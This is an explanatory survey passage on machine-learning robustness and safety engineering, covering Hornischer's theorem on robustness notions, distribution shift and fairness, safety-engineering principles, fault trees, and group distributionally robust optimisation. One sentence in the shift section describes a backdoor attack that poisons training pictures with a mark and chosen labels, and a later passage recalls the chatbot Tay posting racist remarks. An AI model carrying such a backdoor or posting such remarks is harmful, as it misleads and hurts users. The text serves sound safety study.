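The general theorem uses the four principles in place of connectedness and a particular measure of similarity. It implies that if a model shows a trustworthy behaviour on at least one input similar to a given input, it shows that behaviour on all inputs similar to the given one. Trustworthy behaviour then has no decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where a model's output changes.

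To see why, suppose model A reports no obstacle on one picture but does on a similar one, so a small change to the first could trick it. The statement "it reports an obstacle or cannot be tricked into doing so" is then false on the first picture. By Moore-closure the statement is trustworthy, so by the countermodels principle it must be robustly false on some picture. Model A then reports no obstacle on that picture or any similar one, yet a small change to that picture could make it report one, which is a contradiction. The argument adapts Frederic Fitch's 1963 result in the theory of knowledge that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

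### Three ways out

**Uniform robustness** uses one fixed ε for all inputs. It satisfies all four principles, so Hornischer's theorem applies. Pictures linked by steps smaller than ε form clusters, and a trustworthy output must be the same across each cluster. This requirement is harmless when every picture of one class is far from every picture of the other. In many tasks the classes are not so far apart, and Hornischer concludes that uniform robustness is too strong.

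How much the theorem limits a system depends on which inputs count as similar. Hornischer notes that "similar" could also mean "the same scene in different light". Each cluster would then be a single scene, and the designers of model A want the output to stay constant as the light on a scene changes. But if the light can fail completely, a lorry and an empty road produce the same black picture. That picture joins the two clusters, so the output must again be the same for both. The designers can avoid this by ending the domain before total darkness, and beyond that limit they need something other than a camera.

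**Non-uniform robustness** requires only that each input have some margin, which may shrink towards zero near the decision boundary. It also has the advantage of not depending on which of the usual measures of distance the designers choose. However, the countermodels principle no longer holds. The statement "it reports an obstacle or cannot be tricked into doing so" now fails only on the boundary, and every picture on the boundary has neighbours off it, so the failure is never robust.

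Hornischer judges this notion too weak. Suppose a network computes a score between 0 and 1 and reports a stop sign whenever the score exceeds 0.9. Typical networks compute continuous functions, so a picture with a score of 0.9001 has some neighbourhood in which all scores stay above 0.9. By this notion, every such network is robust in reporting stop signs, even a badly trained one. The neighbourhood could be smaller than the smallest difference a computer can represent. Requiring a minimum size would bring back uniform robustness and its problems. Hornischer suggests instead using a measure of similarity closer to human perception than differences between pixels, but researchers have not agreed on one.

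**Probabilistic robustness** requires a behaviour to hold on most similar inputs rather than all of them. For each input, the designers choose a probability distribution that gives nearby inputs more weight, and a behaviour is robust at that input if its probability exceeds a threshold, say 2/3. Full factivity fails, because a model can behave one way on an input and another way on most of its neighbours. The theorem still holds with a weaker form of factivity, which Hornischer finds plausible here, so another principle must also fail.

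His example has two states, which could be pictures a and b. Model A reports an obstacle only on a. A random small change to a leaves it unchanged with probability 3/4 and turns it into b with probability 1/4, while a change to b gives either picture with probability 1/2. After a change to a, model A reports an obstacle with probability 3/4, which is above the threshold, so the report is robust. After a change to b, the probability is 1/2, so neither "obstacle" nor its absence is robust. The boundary remains, but the countermodels principle fails because model A does not robustly refrain from reporting an obstacle on either picture.

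Hornischer calls this a promising intermediate notion that needs more work. One difficulty is the lottery paradox, in which each of many statements can pass a probability threshold although their combination does not. Suppose a street scene holds 20 objects and each label has a 95% chance of surviving a small change. Every label then passes a 90% threshold, but if the labels fail independently, the chance that all 20 survive is only 36%. A car that plans its path from the whole scene needs all of them to survive together. Stability under random changes also gives little protection against an attacker, as Hendrycks's example of the ten shifted numbers showed.

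| Notion | Requirement | What it gives up | Hornischer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One fixed margin for all inputs | Non-trivial trustworthy behaviour | Too strong |
| Non-uniform | Some margin for each input | Countermodels | Too weak |
| Probabilistic | Same behaviour on most similar inputs | Full factivity, and countermodels in the example | Promising, unfinished |

The theorem rules out one specification, a fixed margin around every trustworthy output, including those near the boundary. It does not show that robust obstacle detectors are impossible. A manufacturer can still promise a margin for pictures well away from the boundary and admit that there is none for pictures close to it.

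### Safety problems as kinds of shift

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, compare definitions from both fields to examine whether they are partly studying the same problem. They find that some methods for handling a particular kind of shift also serve a safety goal, and that some definitions match so closely that methods from either field could be used in the other. In a backdoor attack, for instance, an attacker adds a small mark to some training pictures and gives those pictures a label of their choice. The model learns to rely on the mark, much as the roadside detector trained on game scenes relied on their texture. In both cases, a feature that predicts the label in training stops predicting it in use.

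One of their links, between a kind of shift and a kind of fairness, is easy to follow step by step. Let E be the environment, here day or night. Under generalised label shift, there is some feature Φ(x) of the picture, perhaps the outline of what lies ahead, that has the same distribution in every environment once the correct label is fixed:

P(Φ(x) | y, E = day) = P(Φ(x) | y, E = night).

Now let the model compute its output from Φ(x) alone. It reports an obstacle when Φ(x) falls in a certain set of values. Given the correct label, Φ(x) is equally likely to fall in that set by day and by night, so

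P(report | y, E = day) = P(report | y, E = night).

With two groups of people in place of day and night, this condition is equalized odds, a standard fairness criterion. It requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the model make each prediction equally often in both groups. A method that finds such a Φ for lighting could therefore help a hospital whose model misses a disease more often in one group of patients than in another.

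Under equalized odds, a model's overall error still changes with the frequency of obstacles, although engineers can calculate by how much. Suppose model A misses 10% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear pictures, both by day and by night. If 20% of day pictures and 5% of night pictures contain an obstacle, its error is 2.8% by day and about 1.5% by night. Equalized odds also doesn't require good performance. A detector that misses 60% of obstacles at all hours can satisfy it, and so does one that never reports an obstacle. In real darkness, there may be no useful feature that is also equally distributed by day and by night.

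Liu and colleagues also give a formula for the appearance of a new class, which earlier authors had treated as part of other kinds of shift. In open-set label shift, a label has zero probability in training and a positive probability in deployment, while images of the known classes look the same as in training. They link this shift to the need for models to express uncertainty about objects outside the known classes. The requirement that known classes look the same is strict. It would cover an unfamiliar animal on a familiar road, but not one that arrives with the first snow, because the known obstacles would look different too.

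Liu and colleagues' notion of safety is the larger limit. It covers four areas: security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", by which they mean wider access to AI research. For example, they link a form of covariate shift to the pruning of training data, which they count as a safety goal because it lets researchers with small computing budgets train and examine models. They acknowledge that there are many other safety issues, but none of their definitions includes how harmful an outcome is, which is the starting point of Varshney's definition of safety.

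### Conversations without a known distribution

Probabilistic claims about robustness need a distribution over inputs. A car manufacturer may be able to estimate one by logging journeys, looking up how often it snows, and counting the hours of darkness. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that nobody has a comparable basis for open-ended conversation with a language model. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs is easy, but doing so gives no reason to think that future conversations will follow it.

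We cannot tell from past conversations alone what process will produce the next ones. What people type depends on their choices, the model's previous replies, the interface and the task, and a change to any of these can change the inputs. A claim such as "the model answers 99% of requests safely" therefore depends on a substantive assumption about who will use the model and how. If no one can justify that assumption, a benchmark average is not a guarantee for the intended use, according to Mukundan and colleagues.

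Two medical studies show the gap between what a test establishes and how a system performs in use. Draelos and colleagues (2026) put 222 patients' questions to four public chatbots, and physicians classed between 5% and 13% of the answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The study establishes that the chatbots can give harmful advice, but it does not estimate how often they do so in routine use. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, yet people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Users supplied a different distribution of inputs from the one used to test the models alone, and some left out information that the model needed.

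The argument is stronger in some settings than in others. A company that handles millions of conversations a day can probably predict next week's fairly well from last week's, at least while the product and its users stay the same. Predictions are least reliable after a new release or when a new group of users arrives, which is also when a guarantee would be most valuable. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution. A model that only sorts one insurer's claim forms might qualify. For other systems, they recommend testing on scenarios and across plausible environments, setting explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages and tools, and narrowing the claims to match.

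The meaning of a robustness claim also depends on which probability it concerns. Hornischer applies probabilistic robustness to a language model asked for an interesting fact about Paris. The model picks its words partly at random, and its answer mentions Paris robustly if the probability of a mention is high enough. That probability comes from the model's own procedure for choosing words, so engineers can estimate it by asking the same question many times. They need no assumption about users because the question is fixed. Repeated sampling cannot show how many users will ask that question or what the others will ask instead.

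## Design strategies taken from safety engineering

When nobody can justify a probability distribution over future inputs, designers need methods that do not depend on one, and older branches of engineering have many. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles from the literature and groups them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney applied these categories to machine learning, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) developed them further in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*.

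### Inherently safe design

Inherently safe design removes a hazard from a system instead of controlling it. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes this as the recommended first step in safety engineering. For example, airship builders can use a gas that does not burn instead of adding equipment to keep hydrogen from igniting. They then do not need to foresee the ways in which hydrogen might catch fire.

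In machine learning, the hazard is a pattern in the training data that will not hold in use. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of Kästner's book, mentions models that mistook dogs in snow for wolves and failed to recognise cows on beaches because they relied on each animal's usual background. Deep neural networks learn such patterns because doing so raises accuracy, and people can hardly predict how a complex model will behave when a pattern no longer holds.

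Varshney suggests two ways to keep these patterns out of a model. Designers can require a model that people can interpret, such as a sum of five weighted terms. If one term in a lender's model is the applicant's footwear, an examiner can see it and remove it. Designers can also exclude from the start any feature that does not cause the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not accept an after-the-fact explanation of a complex model as a substitute for an interpretable one, because the explanation is not the rule the model applies.

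Both restrictions are useful because they reduce epistemic uncertainty about what the model will do when conditions change. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does not aim for either property, so designers must restrict which models the learning algorithm may choose. Varshney concedes that this may reduce accuracy on data from the training distribution, but holds that the system is still safer.

Suppose the designers of model A, the obstacle detector, photographed most of their obstacles in a car park with yellow lines, so yellow paint helps to predict an obstacle. If they build the model not to use this cue, its error on ordinary test images rises from 2% to 3%, but its error on roads without yellow paint falls from 12% to 5%. The model without the cue then has the lower average error if more than one picture in eight comes from such roads. The designers can measure the one-point loss before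 they sell any cars, but the gain appears only on roads they have not photographed, so an ordinary test favours the model with the cue.

Removing an unreliable cue from a model's inputs is easier with loan data than with images. A designer can delete a column from a loan table, but an image has no separate field for yellow paint, and someone first has to suspect that the paint is a problem. Removing this cue protects a self-driving car on any unpainted road, including kinds of road that nobody listed. It doesn't help in snow if the snow hides the shapes the model relies on instead.

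The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) counts a measure as inherent if it eliminates a hazard or reduces it until its consequences are tolerable. Narrowing the task also fits this definition, although Varshney discusses only models and features. For example, a manufacturer could use model A only in a shuttle that travels at 15 km/h on a fenced road. The fence keeps out most obstacles, and a collision at 15 km/h involves a sixteenth of the energy of one at 60 km/h, regardless of what the camera failed to recognise.

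Hendrycks suggests using several specialised AI systems instead of one general system, so that no single system controls a whole process. But Dietterich (2024) explains in *AI in Open Worlds*, a review of progress since his earlier address, that a network trained only to separate its known classes learns only the features it needs for that, and may be unable to represent anything new. The shuttle's designers therefore have good reason to restrict its roads and speed, but little reason to restrict the variety of its training images.

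### Reserves, fuses and audits

A safety reserve is strength beyond the expected need. With a safety factor of 2, an engineer makes a beam strong enough for twice the largest load it is expected to carry. Hansson explains that safety factors compensate for unexpectedly high loads and poor materials, as well as imperfect theories, unknown ways of failing and human error. A probability calculation cannot properly account for the last three, because it cannot correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

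Varshney's counterpart to a beam's spare strength is to choose the model whose largest shortfall from the best possible model, across a range of conditions, is smallest. Fairness can require a reserve too. If the risk of harm to a protected group may be at most 5/4 of the risk to others, a pedestrian detector that misses 4% of other pedestrians may miss at most 5% of wheelchair users. Engineers don't need to list every cause of extra load on a beam, because a crowd, a lorry and a snowdrift all act on it as weight. Images have no such common quantity, so training the detector for every mix of day and night gives it no particular reserve against snow.

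Safe fail means that a system remains safe when it stops doing its job. A fuse, for example, melts when the current is too high, whatever the cause. For a model, Varshney proposes the reject option, a rule that lets it decline to answer and pass the case to a person. A doctor can look at a rejected scan the next morning, but a car may have only milliseconds to respond. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider the only suitable measures at that speed to be ones that stop the operation in a reasonable way, like the dead man's switch on a train. Unlike the fuse, a model with a reject option must first detect that an input is unfamiliar, and its confidence is unreliable where it has no training data.

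Procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and posted warnings, lie outside a system's core functions. Varshney's examples for machine learning are software that guides non-specialists in choosing training data and tests, and openness to public inspection. Inspectors need the data as well as the source code, because a model's behaviour depends as much on its data. An auditor who asks in which months the engineers took model A's pictures might discover that winter is missing and add it to the list of conditions, but this depends on somebody thinking to ask.

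### Dietterich's eight ideas and what came of them

Dietterich approached the same problem from AI research. Four of his eight ideas deal with known unknowns, the uncertainties that a system's model already represents. In **robust optimisation**, designers look for the best plan against an imaginary adversary who can alter the numbers in the model. Planning against an unrestricted adversary often leads to a very poor plan, so designers set a budget that limits the adversary's changes and measure how much performance falls as the budget grows. **Regularisation**, a penalty on complex models that almost all machine learning uses, can be equivalent to robust optimisation. In the linear support vector machine, a type of classifier, the size of the penalty equals an adversary's budget for altering the training examples.

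**Risk-sensitive objectives** give more weight to bad outcomes. A conservation plan can have a good average result even though the species dies out in 25% of cases. A planner can instead optimise conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. In Dietterich's illustration, this raises that mean from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up some of the best outcomes. The resulting plan is also the best against an adversary who can make any course of events up to ten times as probable. **Robust inference** treats the probabilities as uncertain, for example by reasoning with a set of distributions instead of one.

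The other four ideas are for unknown unknowns:

- **Detect model failures.** Dietterich's group tried to make its insect classifier reject pictures when its confidence was low. At the balance point, it wrongly rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted as many of the new objects. In another test, the group trained a detector on the letters A and B. To miss fewer than 5% of the other letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.
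- **Use causal models.** Predictions from these carry over to a new situation as long as the causal variables stay the same.
- **Use a portfolio of methods.** A program called SATzilla chooses among several solvers for logic problems. It solved 92% of a benchmark within the time limit, compared with 80% for the best single solver. SATzilla's solvers can check whether they have found a solution, but machine learning models cannot check their predictions in this way.
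- **Expand the model.** A system that represents more of the world has fewer gaps, but each addition may introduce an error that spreads through its reasoning.

Eight years later, Dietterich judged that existing methods for detecting novelty perform poorly with deep learning. One of the better methods takes the largest score that a network computes for any known class and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. It ranked a random new object as more novel than a random known one with a probability between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Dietterich attributes the poor performance to the network detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. It would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because it would ignore the wings.

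Expanding the model has worked much better. Foundation models, which developers train on as much data as they can find, have brought what Dietterich calls revolutionary improvements in how networks represent the world. Even if such a model's training data included no Onewheel, a self-balancing board with a single wheel, the model would probably have the features to distinguish one from known objects. Dietterich warns that what these models learn may still be unreliable. For model A, this progress suggests starting from a network trained on pictures of all kinds, including snow, and then training it on obstacles.

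### Protection outside the model

Hendrycks and Kästner pay more attention to the system around the model. Kästner recommends making actions undoable where possible, which works for a thermostat setting but not for a fatal collision. He also recommends guardrails, which are controls outside the model that limit the harm from a wrong prediction. For example, a pressure sensor in a train door can stop the door from closing on a passenger the camera missed.

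Both books include redundancy, meaning several components that can do the same job. Hendrycks adds defence in depth, or several layers of protection, and suggests that each layer often removes about 90% of the remaining risk. Three layers would then let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one dangerous case in 1,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) states explicitly that this multiplication assumes the layers fail independently. If all three layers are models that read the same camera, and 1% of dangerous cases occur in snow that blinds them all, the share that gets through is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times as high.

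*Planning for Mistakes* reports that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes and recommends combining different sensors. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise finds that hardware redundancy, a standard measure in nuclear power, carries over poorly to the most advanced AI systems.

Even an imperfect extra layer of protection can be worthwhile when the risk calculation may be wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. The estimated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the consequences would be disastrous if the estimate were wrong. The Titanic, supposedly unsinkable, carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

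The table compares the four lists. The matches are approximate, since some measures serve several purposes.

| Purpose | Varshney | Dietterich | Hendrycks | Kästner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Inherently safe design | Causal models | – | – |
| Keep a reserve for bad cases | Safety reserves | Robust optimisation, regularisation, risk-sensitive objectives, robust inference | – | – |
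| Detect trouble and respond | Safe fail | Detecting model failures | Fail-safes, negative feedback | Mistake detection and recovery |
| Have more than one protection | – | Portfolios | Redundancy, defence in depth | Redundancy, guardrails |
| Limit what a mistake can affect | – | – | Least privilege, separation of duties | Containment, undoable actions |
| Involve people | Procedural safeguards | – | Transparency | Humans in the loop |
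| Learn more about the world | – | Expanding the model | Antifragility | – |

Detecting trouble and responding to it is the only strategy that appears in all four lists, although Dietterich found detection to be weak. Antifragility, the ability to improve after a failure, can be dangerous. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in 2016 to learn from people on Twitter, and took it offline after 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist remarks.

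### One hazard in a fault tree and a failure-mode table

Engineers need to know where to apply these measures, and hazard analysis is the usual way to find out. Kästner describes methods that work backward from an accident and others that work forward from a component. Suppose the car with model A also has a simple radar that brakes when something is close ahead. A fault tree starts with the accident, here a collision with an object in the lane, and breaks it down into causes. The collision requires all three of these events:

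1. An object is in the lane.
2. The camera system reports nothing, because model A makes a mistake, the lens is dirty or the camera is defective.
3. The radar does not brake, because it is defective, its software has crashed or the driver has switched it off.

Kästner advises against breaking down the model's mistake any further, since engineers can rarely say exactly what causes one. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that causes the accident but would not cause it if any one of them were missing. This tree has 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 of them, such as "object in lane, model A makes a mistake, radar defective". The engineers can add a second radar, so that both would have to be defective to contribute to the collision. They can also make the car stop whenever the radar software stops sending output. A crash of that software then can't contribute to the collision, which leaves six minimal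 cut sets.

A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from each component. To find failure modes, engineers can borrow guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late" from a related method called HAZOP. Part of the table for the car might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Effect | Possible sign | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Reports no obstacle when there is one | Collision ahead | Radar detects an object | Radar brakes |
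| Model A | Reports more obstacles than there are | Car stops in moving traffic | Radar detects nothing | Slow down and leave the lane |
| Model A | Reports an obstacle late | Hard braking or collision | Radar detects the object first | Lower speed |
| Camera | Dirty lens | Any of the above | Blurred pictures | Clean the lens |

The second row shows a hazard that could not appear in the fault tree, because the tree began with a collision ahead. Full tables also rate each failure's severity so that engineers know which to deal with first.

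### Why the list is never complete

Neither analysis included wet snow that covers the lens and the radar together. In the tree, a collision requires an object and two separate failures, but an object and one snowfall are enough. A fault tree lists the conditions under which something happens, so it is subject to the qualification problem, which Dietterich illustrated with the potato in the tail pipe. Kästner accepts that fault trees are never really complete, and states in his *Safety* chapter that no technique is guaranteed to find every hazard.

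Accidents in which no part fails, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, are also easy to miss. Hendrycks points out that normally diligent operators may pay less attention once they believe a machine has taken over part of their job. A safety case, a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe, can have similar gaps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests reviewing safety cases alongside risk cases prepared by outside experts.

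Designing against a list of known hazards can make a system more fragile. Dietterich describes the usual procedure as listing the hazards, adding a margin around each, and then optimising the design for cost or weight. Optimisation removes any strength not needed to withstand those hazards with their margins, so the result is "robust yet fragile". It withstands the known hazards but may fail after a small change that nobody considered.

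Near misses can help extend the list if engineers recognise them. In one of Dietterich's examples, a pedestrian jumps out of the way of an automated car. The car's records contain no violation, because they show it kept the required distance of 2 metres. To find the hazard, engineers have to ask what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich also recommends keeping the design process on standby so engineers can revise the system quickly after a surprise.

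Some safeguards work without a complete list of hazards because they do not need to identify the cause. Notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish active safeguards, which must detect and correct a hazard, from passive ones, which protect by their presence. The reject option is active, while the shuttle's fence is passive. Hendrycks's example of a lift brake is nearly passive. Cable tension holds the brake open, so it closes if the tension is lost for any reason.

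Software can imitate the lift brake by making the safe action the default. *SoK* (2024), a review of secure design, quotes a classic rule for computer access: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." By analogy, the car would move only while it has positive evidence of a clear road, instead of moving until it recognises an obstacle. It would then not need to identify an unlisted object to stop for it, but the evidence must not come from model A alone, which might label a snow-covered object "clear road". Another approach is to monitor the effects of an error, whatever its cause. In *Planning for Mistakes*, a separate controller brakes a speeding train when a motion sensor shows that it is leaning dangerously in a curve.

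According to the MIT notes, passive safeguards restrict the design more than active ones and are not always feasible. A manufacturer can limit a shuttle to 15 km/h and fence its route, but cannot do the same for a car that people buy to drive on motorways. Such a car has to rely more on active safeguards, and therefore on detecting that something is wrong.

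## Training against a set of possible distributions

Designers can also build some protection into a model during training, so that the model does not have to detect changes in conditions after deployment. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, compare this approach with adaptation using the example of driving in fog. An adaptive driver checks how thick the fog is and adjusts the fog lights to match. A robust driver goes slowly the whole time and needs no new information, but arrives late on clear evenings. Robust training may similarly reduce performance in the expected conditions, and it takes more computation.

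The main formal method is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Designers choose a collection Q of distributions, the uncertainty set, and look for the model f whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest:

min over f of max over q in Q of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows q.

DRO trains the model as if an adversary will see it and then pick the distribution in Q on which it does worst. If Q contains only the distribution of the training examples, the adversary has no choice and DRO is the same as ERM. Otherwise the result depends heavily on Q, which operations researchers call an ambiguity set.

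### What the adversary may change

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses three standard families of sets of distributions. The first limits each distribution's φ-divergence from the data, the second limits its Wasserstein distance from the data, and the third limits its moments, such as the mean and covariance. Moments are of little use for pictures, because two collections can have the same average pixel values and look nothing alike.

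A φ-divergence, also called an f-divergence, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same example. It is D(q, p) = E[φ(q(x, y)/p(x, y))], where (x, y) follows p and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The choice φ(t) = t log t gives the well-known Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that a limit δ on this divergence lets the adversary reweight the training examples. The adversary chooses weights rᵢ to maximise

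(1/n) Σ rᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with rᵢ ≥ 0, (1/n) Σ rᵢ = 1 and (1/n) Σ φ(rᵢ) ≤ δ.

The adversary can double the weight of a dark picture, but it must then reduce the weight of other pictures. It cannot add a new picture, because anything with zero probability in training has zero probability in every distribution in the set.

A simpler rule caps every weight at 1/α. The adversary then gives the maximum weight to the share α of examples with the highest losses, so the worst expected loss is the average over those examples, which is the conditional value at risk that Dietterich described for planning. If eight pictures have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3, the average loss is 0.48, but the conditional value at risk for α = 0.2 is the mean of the two highest losses, which is 2.

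The Wasserstein distance permits a different kind of change. It is the smallest average distance over which someone would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other:

W(p, q) = min over π of E[d(z, z′)], where (z, z′) follows π.

Here π is a plan that pairs each example z from p with an example z′ from q. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can create new pictures by moving every picture by 0.5, or a tenth of them by 5. Being able to create new examples matters even without a shift. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) explains that a KL set around a finite sample contains a continuous true distribution with probability 0, while a Wasserstein set can contain it.

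A Wasserstein set could in principle include snow. Suppose a snowy picture lies at a distance of 40 from the same scene in sunshine. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can make at most 1.25% of the pictures snowy. Covering a trip entirely in snow would take a radius of 40, but that radius would also let the adversary erase the pedestrian from every picture, because doing so changes far fewer pixels. No model could do well against such an adversary.

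### Turning the worst case into something a computer can train on

A computer cannot search through all distributions within a given distance of the data. A dual form, which is an equivalent problem with the maximum and minimum rearranged, avoids this. For the Wasserstein set with radius ρ, it is

max over q with W(q, p) ≤ ρ of E_q[ℓ(z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_p[ max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − γ c(z, z′)) ] },

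where c(z, z′) is the cost of moving z to z′ and W uses the same cost. On the right, the adversary deals with each training picture separately and pays a price γ per unit of movement. Suppose a picture has a loss of 0.2, an alteration of cost 1 would raise it to 1.5, and an alteration of cost 3 would raise it to 2.0. At a price of 0.5, the alterations are worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 and 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the adversary makes the cheaper one. At a price of 2 neither is worth making, and the picture stays as it is.

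In practice, engineers take each training picture, search for a nearby version on which the model does worse, and train on that version. Finding the best γ at every step would take too long, so *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) fixes it in advance, as is usual. Fixing γ makes the guarantee for a chosen radius approximate.

The adversary's powers are easiest to understand when the set consists of mixtures of named groups, such as day and night. If P_g is the distribution of group g, the set contains every distribution Σ w_g P_g with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. DRO therefore reduces to

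min over f of max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows P_g.

This adversary can make every picture a night picture, but cannot single out the night pictures that the model gets wrong.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose the designers of model A, which errs on 2% of day pictures and 20% of night pictures, also train a model B that errs on 5% of day pictures and 8% of night pictures. On the usual mix of 95% day and 5% night, A's average error is 2.9% and B's is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 8% = 5.15%, so ERM selects A. Group DRO selects B because its worst-group error is 8%, compared with 20% for A.

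A narrower set can reverse that choice. The two models have the same average error when 20% of the pictures were taken at night. If Q contains only mixes with at most 15% night pictures, the worst errors are 4.7% for A and 5.45% for B, so DRO picks A. If Q allows up to 40% night pictures, the worst errors are 9.2% for A and 6.2% for B, so DRO picks B.

Varshney's safety reserves compare a model with the best that anyone could achieve in each condition. Let θ stand for the unknown condition, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h in that condition, and R*(θ) for the lowest risk achievable by someone who knew θ. The two reserves, which designers can limit or minimise, are

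- the largest ratio, max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ), which corresponds to an engineer's safety factor, and
- the largest difference, or regret, max over θ of (R(h, θ) − R*(θ)), which corresponds to a safety margin.

Nobody knows the lowest achievable error for these pictures, so the reference in each condition is the lower of the two models' errors, which is 2% by day and 8% by night.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Choice |
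|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the usual mix | 2.9% | 5.15% | A |
| Worst-group error | 20% | 8% | B |
| Largest regret | 12 points, at night | 3 points, by day | B |
| Largest ratio | 2.5, at night | 2.5, by day | Tie |

The two criteria disagree because the ratio is 2.5 both for a rise from 2% to 5% and for a rise from 8% to 20%, although the first means 30 extra mistakes per 1,000 pictures and the second means 120. The ratio is also sensitive to models that nobody would use. If the designers trained a third model that errs on 1% of day pictures and 30% of night pictures, the reference by day would fall to 1%. Model B's largest ratio would rise to 5 while Model A's stayed at 2.5, so the ratio criterion would pick A. Regret would still favour B, whose largest regret would be 4 points, compared with 12 for A.

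Regret also has an advantage over the worst-group error when one condition is hard for every model. Suppose the car drives through unlit tunnels, where A gets 40% of pictures wrong and B gets 41% wrong. The worst-group error then depends only on the tunnels, so minimizing it means choosing A, even though A is 12 points worse at night. The largest regret is still 12 points for A and 3 for B, so minimizing the largest regret means choosing B.

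Snow belongs to neither group, so it affects none of these figures. If model B missed every obstacle in snow and model A missed none, group DRO and the regret criterion would still select B.

### Group DRO step by step

Designers rarely have two finished models to compare. They need a way of training one model for its worst group, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that does this by adjusting the group weights and the model in turn:

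1. Give each group a starting weight, such as 0.5 for day and 0.5 for night.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training picture from it.
3. Compute the model's loss on the picture, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the picture, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
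6. Return to step 2.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the loss is 2.0 on a night picture and 0.2 on a day picture. The first night picture multiplies the night weight by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, which raises it from 0.5 to 0.61. Step 4 then lowers it to 0.55. If the losses did not change, 20 pictures from each group would raise the night weight to about 0.97. In a successful run, the larger steps on night pictures reduce the night loss, and the night weight stops growing once the two losses are about equal.

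An earlier algorithm used only the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, their gradual version has a guaranteed bound on expected error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but the method worked well on them in the experiments and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It requires a group label for every training example, but the finished model does not need group labels to make predictions.

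Fixed weights cannot always replace this procedure. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example with two data points. For the model that is best in the worst case, the larger of the two losses is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the losses gives a model whose larger loss is 1.

### Why large networks gained little at first

The 2019 experiments used three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the label. Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land, and only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. The task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures show blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that may agree or contradict each other, and words such as "never" usually indicate a contradiction. The figures below are test accuracies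 on the worst group.

| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

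With standard training, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, and they reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group. A model with almost no training loss is close to optimal for both the average and the worst group, so reweighting the groups can barely improve it. The errors came on new examples. A network can fit each of the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land individually without learning anything that helps it classify another. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy did rise by 17 points, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the standard results as showing no improvement.

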